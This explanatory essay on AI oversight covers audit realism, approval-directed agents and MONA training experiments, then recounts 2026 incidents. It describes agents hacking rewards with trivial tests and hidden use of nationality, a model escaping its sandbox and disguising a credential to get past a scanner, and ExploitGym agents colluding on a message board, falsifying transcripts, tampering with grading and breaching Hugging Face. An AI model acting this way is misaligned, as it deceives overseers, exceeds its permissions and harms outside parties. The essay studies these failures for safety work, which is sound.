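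Ahlqvist and colleagues had a separate copy of the target model review each message before the auditor sent it. The copy criticised anything that looked artificial, the auditor revised the message, and the copy picked the most realistic version. This made audits more convincing for all four models, but concerning behaviour did not change in the same direction for all of them.

| Model | Audit taken for real, before | Audit taken for real, after | Concerning behaviour |
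|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The scenarios also changed, so recognition alone does not explain these differences. The realistic audits were longer and more gradual, and their requests were less openly harmful. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blatant requests but went along with harm that was part of routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored badly mainly for drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits lacked the situations that had led to those steps.

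Experiments that change a model's internal activity but not the scenario separate the two causes better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour on safety tests. The size and direction of the effect differed between models, so an overseer can't correct for this awareness by adding a fixed margin to the test results.

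Making audits more realistic also uses computing power that could go towards a longer search. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used about the same amount to let the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30, the worst behaviour they found was more serious, but the audits were less realistic. They recommend the longer search for current models, which rarely seem to adapt their behaviour to tests, and the more realistic audits if developers suspect that a model does.

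For agents that write code, developers can remove some of the artificial parts of a test. Dish, an add-on to Petri that Meridian Labs developed with the AI Security Institute, runs the target model inside the software it uses in production, with its real instructions and tools. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' coding audits, a setup of this kind raised the share of audits that Sonnet 4.6 took to be real from 9% to 21%, but GPT-5.5 still took only 3% to be real. Other clues come from the subject of the test itself. According to the AI Security Institute's case study, many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a model given such work has good reason to suspect a test.

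## Training experiments that limit an AI to strategies its overseer understands

Audits and AI critics are meant to show people more of what an AI might do. Developers could instead change how they train an AI, so that it has no reason to learn strategies its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area under a spotlight. They try to keep the agent inside that area, while most work on scalable oversight aims to widen it.

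### Choosing what an overseer would approve of

Paul Christiano proposed an early version of this approach in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead choose whatever action best served its goal, even if nobody could see why that action would work.

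Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them, so whichever of them is weaker limits how well he does. If Hugh is a mediocre chess player and rates each move as a whole, Arthur will avoid a brilliant move that Hugh would think is a mistake.

Hugh can still gain a lot from this, mainly because Arthur predicts the ratings and Hugh rarely has to give them. The imagined Hugh can have assistants, powerful computers and hours to consider a choice that Arthur makes in a second. He can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. Billions of well-judged small decisions could produce a program that plays far better than Hugh. Arthur could also help Hugh rate a more capable successor, much as in recursive reward modelling.

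Hugh has to scale his ratings carefully, because they affect which risks Arthur takes. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so he crosses. If Hugh rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and any detour 0.995, Arthur still expects 0.99 for crossing, so he takes the detour.

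Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail more gently than goal-directed ones. If the overseer rated actions carelessly, an approval-directed agent would do careless work, and the overseer would soon notice. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because the overseer might correct the goal.

An agent that maximises approval might still look for actions that Hugh misjudges, as in the example of the 1,000 plans. Christiano answered that Hugh's approval should also guide the steps of Arthur's thinking. Arthur would not then start searching for Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it.

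### Rewarding each step before its results are known

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each action only according to that action's reward. The approval is far-sighted because the overseer rates how useful the action looks for the rest of the job.

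Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose its action at step i to maximise

rᵢ + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …],

where rᵢ is the reward for the current step, the terms in brackets are the rewards for all later steps, and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises

Iᵢ + Aᵢ,

where I is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. David Lindner, who helped to develop MONA, explained to the podcast AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward is often zero for intermediate steps, since the agent hasn't achieved anything yet. Approval then has to provide all the guidance.

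Suppose the hospital's agent works in two steps. In the first, it either drafts a new staff rota or adds an unused setting to the timing software, and the staff score this step out of 10 for how useful it looks. In the second, it puts the rota or the setting into effect and receives one point of reward for each minute the recorded wait falls.

| First step | Approval | Reward for second step | Ordinary training compares | MONA compares |
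|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a rota | 6 | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Add an unused setting | 1 | 55 | 56 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours the setting because it makes the trick with the clock possible, whereas MONA favours the rota. MONA does this even if the staff don't recognise the setting as the start of a trick, as long as they see no use for it. This is MONA's main attraction for an overseer who cannot list or detect every harmful strategy.

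The approval can come from a person, a written rule, another AI or a model trained on people's ratings. Developers could even commission a research project to rate a single type of action. The approval must not depend on what happened after the agent acted. The agent may explain its action before the overseer rates it, but it could use the explanation to persuade the overseer to approve a bad action.

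### What the theorem shows

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the agent's incentives using a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward used to train that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run from each action through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent can gain by controlling any of those situations.

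In MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval for its current action. It gains nothing by preparing a trick for later, even if it knows how the trick would work. It also gains nothing by making the overseer easier to fool next week. But it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

The theorem doesn't rule out multi-step reward hacks. For example, the hospital's staff might approve of adding a setting to the timing software to repair a real fault. One more step would then shorten the recorded wait, and the agent would be rewarded for taking it. An agent might also have learned a general tendency to exploit rewards from other parts of its training. Farquhar and colleagues consider hacks that an agent stumbles into much less dangerous than ones it plans, since a long trick that looks like success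 is hard to find by accident.

If the approval for each action exactly matched the future reward that the best possible strategy would earn after it, the agent would learn that strategy. If the approval instead matched what a human expert would achieve by taking over after that action, the agent would do at least as well as the expert, because at every move it could pick the position from which the expert would do best, which may not be the one the expert would have chosen. MONA can therefore train agents that outperform people, but both results depend on the approval being accurate.

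### Writing tests and then code

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings, giving both methods the same feedback in each. The methods differed only in whether rewards from later steps influenced the training of earlier ones.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a programming problem in plain English. It had to write ten tests for a solution and then the solution itself. Another copy of Gemini graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the solution depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

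After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training had learned to write trivial tests. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed all ten. The agent trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and called Python's built-in sorting function. The MONA agent scored lower on the reward used in training but higher on tests the researchers had held back. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training ten times with each method.

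MONA didn't depend on the grader detecting that the tests were too easy. Easy tests received no more reward than thorough ones at the first step, and the benefit they brought at the second step didn't count. Both agents tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

The experiment is weaker evidence that MONA can teach an agent something new. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. Some of its later progress may have come from learning to ignore that instruction.

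### Deciding on loans

The second setting tested whether an agent would use information it was supposed to leave out. Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote an invented loan application without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The researchers generated the applications so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their finances only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

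With ordinary training, the agent scored above 0.4 while almost never setting off the monitor. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The agent's score fell sharply, which showed that nationality was still influencing its decisions. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The monitor's penalty may not have caused the agent to hide its use of nationality. In one run, the researchers reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. It still used nationality without openly mentioning it. Gemini apparently avoided the subject before any of this training. The comparison between the two methods still holds, because MONA removed the benefit of passing the information to the second step.

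### Blocking the camera

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. But it can use a box to block the camera, then push both boxes into the hole. Even if this takes 20 extra moves, the agent loses only 0.2 points for them and gains 1 for the second box.

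Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's behaviour for different horizons (the number of future steps whose rewards count). The agent delivered one box as intended with MONA's one-step horizon and accurate approval, but it blocked the camera with longer horizons.

Accurate approval was easy to provide here because the researchers already knew the right behaviour and could calculate how much each move helped. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without tampering at some middle range of horizons. The longest horizon that avoided tampering depended on how many boxes it took to block the camera, so an overseer who hadn't foreseen the trick wouldn't know the limit.

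In another version, the researchers started with a neural network that blocked the camera every time, and training it with MONA made it stop. This shows that MONA can remove a habit as well as keep an agent from discovering one, at least in a very small world.

The team also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents sometimes experimented with sharing information about their bidding limits, but they went back to competing under both ordinary training and MONA. Since ordinary training didn't produce collusion, the game couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

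### When approval depends on results

An overseer who simulates what would happen next in order to give better approval can bring back reward hacking. In the loan setting, the researchers had a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, make the loan decision from the agent's rewritten application. They used the score of that decision as approval for the rewriting. The agent soon returned to reward hacking by letting nationality influence the frozen model's decision, even though the training was still short-sighted.

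The simulation had put the later reward back into the approval. The agent no longer had to cooperate with its own future self, but it could gain by influencing the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the job themselves | Rejects plans they couldn't carry out |
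| Predicts whether it would help if the agent carried on | Misjudges the action |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a betting market | Approves a trick that only the predictor has noticed |
| Finishes the job in a simulator and checks the score | The agent steers them into completing a trick |
| Has the AI finish the job in a simulator | Rewards most tricks that work in the simulator |
| Lets the AI finish the job in reality | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

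In the third row, traders might bet that an action will earn a high reward because they have spotted the trick. The overseer would see only the high price and approve. Better forecasts therefore don't always lead to better approval decisions, since the overseer wants to know whether the action helps with the real job, not whether it will score well.

This is an argument against the proposal in *RLHS* to collect ratings after a simulation. Seeing simulated results may show raters that a single piece of advice was bad, but it can also lead them to reward the first step of a longer trick. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep basing approval on foresight and to deal with bad single steps in other ways.

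An overseer's foresight can be wrong. In the study of research ideas by Si and colleagues, expert reviewers overestimated how well the AI's ideas would work by nearly two points out of ten, and the error became clear only through the experiments. MONA relies on the same kind of prediction, so it may reward many steps that look useful but aren't. An overseer worried about disasters may find that wasted effort acceptable.

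### An attempt with learned approval

In real work, nobody can calculate how useful each action is, so developers would probably train a model to predict an overseer's approval. Heath tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026). He first reran the version of the experiment that needs no neural network. For the neural-network version, he used the original team's published data to confirm the contrast between ordinary training and MONA. He then replaced the ideal approval with approval predicted by a trained model.

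| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best calibrated learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from the published data, not a new run, so they don't independently replicate the neural-network result. The last row comes from Heath's own training, which was hundreds of times shorter, and most of his settings had only one run.

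The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% therefore can't show how much worse learned approval is. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to block the camera. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack its reward. The 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety for the same reason.

The learned approval also relied on examples of the reward hack, which an overseer may not have. Heath trained one model to predict whether the agent would behave as intended and another to predict whether it would hack the reward, then subtracted the second prediction from the first. MONA was meant to work against tricks nobody had identified, and testing that would require approval from people or models that had never seen the camera blocked.

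### Whether short-sighted training solves the right problem

Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that training an agent on short-term rewards does not ensure that it will think only about the short term. To win approval for useful steps, an agent has to learn which steps are useful, and it may do so by learning to plan ahead. Defenders of short-sighted training largely accept this point and claim only that the training does not reward long-term tricks.

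Ngo doubted that claim too. Suppose an agent sends an email. Under ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the reply and reward the agent then. Under short-sighted training, the overseer has to judge immediately how useful the email will be. If they do this by predicting the email's results, their approval may encourage much the same behaviour as a reward for results. For example, an overseer who wants a company to grow may approve of every step that gives the agent more money and influence. An overseer who would notice the agent becoming too powerful could penalise that under ordinary training as well.

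One reply is that people are better at judging actions than at writing rewards. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person asked to approve each turn of the wheel would not have approved of circling. Ngo could answer that a person watching the boat during ordinary training would also have noticed the circling.

The test-writing experiment is a better reply, because its grader did not notice the problem under either method. Ordinary training produced the trick and MONA did not, although the feedback was identical. Short-sighted training can therefore help even when the overseer is no better at noticing problems.

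Ngo's concern about usefulness is harder to answer. Grading was easy in the coding experiment, and in Camera Dropbox the approval came from calculating the right behaviour. No experiment has yet shown people guiding an agent through a long and unfamiliar job by approval alone. Defenders hope that debate or teams of AI assistants would make the overseer more capable than the agent, though slower. The agent could then surpass unaided people while its overseer still understood each step. How far this works depends on the scalable oversight methods that MONA was supposed to make less necessary.

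### Treating a written reward as evidence

MONA still takes the immediate reward at face value. An earlier proposal, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), has the agent question the reward. The paper's premise is that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations but may mean little elsewhere.

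In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot, Rob, that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on ground that has only dirt and grass. Rob then encounters lava, which Alice never thought about, so her reward gives lava an arbitrary value. If Rob takes the reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

Inverse reward design has Rob ask which true goals could have led Alice to write this reward. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward if it produced good behaviour in the situations she tested:

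P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × average true value of the resulting behaviour in those situations).

The number β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. If she liked grass, her reward would have produced bad behaviour in her tests, so Rob can be fairly sure that she doesn't. But her tests included no lava, so the same reward would have worked equally well whether she likes lava or hates it, and Rob can't learn from the tests which is true.

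Knowing that he is uncertain is not enough to keep Rob safe. Suppose the target is worth 20 and each move subtracts 1. The direct route takes four moves and crosses two squares of lava, while the detour takes eight. Rob thinks three values for a square of lava are equally likely.

| Value of each lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| +10 | 36 | 12 |
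| Average | 16 | 12 |
| Worst case | −4 | 12 |

If Rob maximises the average, he still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the uncertainty with planning that avoids risk. A planner that compares the worst cases takes the detour.

They tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. In some versions, the designer had built no lava detector, but the cautious robot still avoided the lava using raw sensor readings. In another, two sensors that had always agreed in the designer's tests disagreed about some squares, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

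The hospital's clock is a similar case. The recorded wait and the patients' real wait changed together in all three options the staff considered, so an agent can't tell from the staff's reward which one they cared about. A cautious agent would prefer a plan that shortened both. It would reject starting the clock later, but it could still choose to rearrange the courier's rounds, which nobody on the staff had thought of. Unlike MONA, this approach would not need anyone to approve each step, and the agent could reject the later start even if it took only one action.

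To do this, the agent has to consider that the staff might care about the patients' real wait. If every goal it considers leaves out a kind of harm, caution won't protect anyone from that harm. The agent also has to know which situations the designers had in mind. In a busy hospital it would meet something new every day, and if it avoided every uncertain result, it might do very little.

Designers can reduce this problem by covering more situations, though they still have to anticipate each one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that they write a separate reward for each of several environments and let the robot combine these as evidence of what they want. A car whose designers considered only clear weather should drive cautiously in snow. If they also write a reward that works in snow, the car can drive less cautiously there.

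### Steps small enough to judge

With MONA, the difficulty lies in judging single steps instead of whole strategies, and an agent can still hack the reward within one step. In the coding experiment, for example, the agent could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A chatbot can also hack the reward in one step by telling users what they want to hear. If the hospital's agent could move the clock in a single action, the immediate reward would favour doing so unless the staff's disapproval counted for more.

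Each step therefore has to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't cause unacceptable harm on its own. Sending one message may be a reasonable step, but running a department for a month is not. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this could severely limit the size of steps for highly capable systems, which might do a lot of damage in one short step.

Approving small steps also takes many judgements. If training involves 10,000 jobs of 1,000 steps each, and a person spends ten seconds on every step, approving them all would take almost 28,000 hours. Developers would therefore have to rely on learned approval, whose mistakes the agent could exploit.

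### Giving up good surprises

An agent trained with MONA can use ideas its overseer has not had, because recognising a useful step is usually easier than thinking of one. The hospital's agent could propose new rounds for the courier, and the staff would approve once they saw the blood samples waiting. In this respect, MONA is less restrictive than quantilization.

MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained this way would have had difficulty learning to play Move 37. Likewise, a tenth-century overseer using MONA would have gone without the air conditioner as well as any dangerous inventions.

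Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the bad surprises could do. Suppose that, of every ten strategies people can't follow, nine are each worth 10 more than the best strategy they can follow, and the tenth does harm. Allowing all ten is better on average if the harm is less than 90. A Go program can at most lose a game, so it makes sense to let it surprise people. An AI running a hospital or a power grid could do far more harm. Overseers would also seldom know the proportion of harmful strategies, because they couldn't tell which ones were harmful.

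Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of 2025 with MONA. They judged those systems too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, for the extra assurance to justify the loss of performance. They recommended that developers first improve their monitoring and fix reward hacks as they found them. They made an exception for developers who could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust their monitors to catch them all.

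They were more worried about using a monitor's verdicts as a reward. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Training against a weak monitor can likewise leave the misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Even for the systems of 2025, they advised against combining this reward with ordinary long-horizon training unless the developer could accept an agent that hid its reasoning.

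## What happened when AI agents in use chose strategies nobody had foreseen

Farquhar and colleagues advise improving monitoring and fixing problems as they appear, but this works only if somebody notices the problems in time. In 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed accounts of agents that did things their overseers had not expected, including who noticed and when.

### A model that kept trying

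OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let staff use it on a limited scale, with monitoring, and found failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

Earlier models that hit a restriction in their sandbox (the isolated environment an agent works in) would stop and return to the user. The new model often looked for a way around it. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its results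 there. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job, so OpenAI had little warning from its experience with them.

OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The run had produced a good surprise as well as a bad one, because the model had found a real improvement in how to train the small model. People could confirm the improvement by trying it.

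### Judging the whole trajectory

In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to obtain them. An automated scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential and tried again, and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

Many safeguards judge one action at a time. OpenAI concluded that this no longer works for such models, because each step can look acceptable even when the steps together do something nobody would approve. It paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory so far. The monitor can stop the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the failures into new evaluations. It had found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions in long runs, so it trained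 the model to remember them better.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. Replays also test safeguards only on kinds of failure people have already seen.

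OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed. On 20 July 2026, the day it published this account, its security staff found evidence that agents in OpenAI's evaluations had broken into another company.

### Isolated agents that found each other

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

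Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed others using the same internal service for software packages and left a message there asking for ideas. Roughly 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments,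 and others developed rules for claiming work or vetoing another agent's plan.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI had not included a check of their transcripts. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They therefore spent days trying to fool this check by replacing the programs they were supposed to attack, altering their own transcripts or tampering with the grading.

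The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. By the following afternoon, about 700 agents were taking part. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the agents leading the attack stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

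Unlike the AI in an unforeseen maximum, the agents already had the top score within reach, and they went past it because they were mistaken about the scoring. Even an overseer who knew exactly how OpenAI scored the test would have had to foresee that mistake to predict the agents' strategy.

### The signs people saw

The first message in OpenAI's reconstruction dates from 12 May, two months before the attack. An agent that was missing a file it needed during a training run left a note asking others to upload the file if they found it. People at OpenAI then had several chances to notice what was happening.

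| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders found agents in an ExploitGym run using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
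| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in the next day |

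By 16 July, Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible for the breach, but not which model powered the system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face therefore disclosed the attack before the agents' overseers knew their agents had carried it out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely accepts this and writes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Unlike the hospital staff in the earlier example, who never saw the line about the clock, some people at OpenAI did see the equivalent line, and responders in June understood much of it. But they did not treat it as a reason to stop, and what they knew did not reach everyone who needed it.

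Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea because it amounted to manipulating a real person. But when Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that thought of alerting a human to what was going on, they found only between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

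### What an expert investigator had expected

Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching and was one of the three investigators, later listed five things she had been wrong about when the investigation began. OpenAI had already announced its involvement at that point, so she was trying to picture something she knew had happened.

She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had started several helpers. She had read that agents were leaving notes for each other, and thought this might be a garbled description of the summaries agents write for themselves. She expected the motive to be stealing the answers. Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation for the attack in late July.

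The other two surprises concerned the agents' conduct. Progress on the board often depended on agents that risked failing their own tasks to give the others information. Some agents pressured others to do this. One agent with a large budget left reasoned that its own chances were probably already near zero, so a sacrifice was "rational". Anyone who modelled each agent as pursuing its own score would have predicted much less cooperation. Cotra had also never seen agents make sophisticated efforts to cover up misbehaviour, but these agents put a great deal of work into falsifying their transcripts.

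This is only Cotra's recollection, and she picked the points that surprised her most. It is still informative, because she had thought about AI risk for years and knew the outline of the incident, while an overseer planning the test in June would have known less. In each case, she also underestimated how numerous, well organised or ambitious the agents were.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If each held only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, three people working full time would need more than ten years to read them all.

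They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were themselves hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

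The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst check the summary, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

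The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but they doubt they would have detected any. Unlike researchers in a sandwiching experiment, the investigators had no answer key and could only spot-check.

The findings changed as the investigation went on. The first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the second-to-last day, the investigators discovered that some transcripts were partly false, because agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The falsification affected about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

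The investigation was also narrow in scope. It did not cover the events of May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's response, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

### Whether monitoring the agents' reasoning would have helped

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and another AI model can monitor this reasoning. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the reasoning in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

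The claim is plausible because the agents were so open about what they were doing. One wrote that what they were doing to Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A monitor could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about deceiving the scorer and automated security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. A search for agents that disguised their reasoning to fool the scorer found none.

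But this is a company's test of its own monitor on an incident it had already studied. For its reviews of past runs, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. A monitor that recognises a message board once people know to look for one may still miss the next new strategy. False alarms matter too. With 30,000 agents running, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would call out staff 30 times.

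An earlier alert also helps only if people act on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, but the people who investigated it let the run continue. For the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had covered the June alert, it would probably have stopped the run, since the activity was real, so the rule may matter as much as the extra day.

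Monitoring of this kind works only while models keep writing down what they are thinking. OpenAI later reported that written reasoning had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, so a result from the July agents may not hold for their successors. OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be why the agents gave so little thought to hiding it. Farquhar and colleagues warned that agents might learn to hide suspicious reasoning if developers began to penalise it.

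A monitor that follows one agent also sees only that agent's part of a shared plan. On the board, one agent might look for credentials while another tested them and a third coordinated the attack. The investigators could reconstruct the larger projects only by tracing each message from the transcript of the agent that wrote it to the transcripts of the agents that read it. Trajectory monitoring would have to do something similar to catch a strategy that hundreds of agents carry out together.

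### How often agents do this, and why

Most of the 1,200 agents on the board joined because others were already there, so the 1,200 cases may go back to a handful of agents that left the first messages. Dividing 1,200 by the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched therefore does not give a reliable rate of misbehaviour. The conditions were also unusual, because the tasks were often impossible, the safeguards were reduced and some agents could run for days. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

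In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, in one set of cyber tests. If those runs were independent, the true rate in that setting would probably lie between 4% and 14%. The rate could be different for agents working in a hospital or an office. For agents in ordinary use, the public hears mainly about incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

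The agents' motives are uncertain even in the most closely studied incident. The investigators had an AI analyst classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most were interested in both. It judged that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the search for answers. Written reasoning may also omit part of what led an agent to act, and neither account can establish whether the agents had anything that should be called intent.

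The incident also doesn't show whether overseers with more staff and time would have foreseen it, though there were warning signs to find. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found agents leaving messages for each other and getting round the limits of their environments, sometimes with a reward for doing so. In one run, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that led to the main model in the attack.

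A team that had looked for this in June might have expected agents to try to escape from an impossible task. It probably would not have expected a message board with 1,200 members, since Cotra had more information and still got things wrong. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it searched its records, and nobody ran the same tests with a better-prepared team overseeing them for comparison.

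### Recognisable once somebody looked

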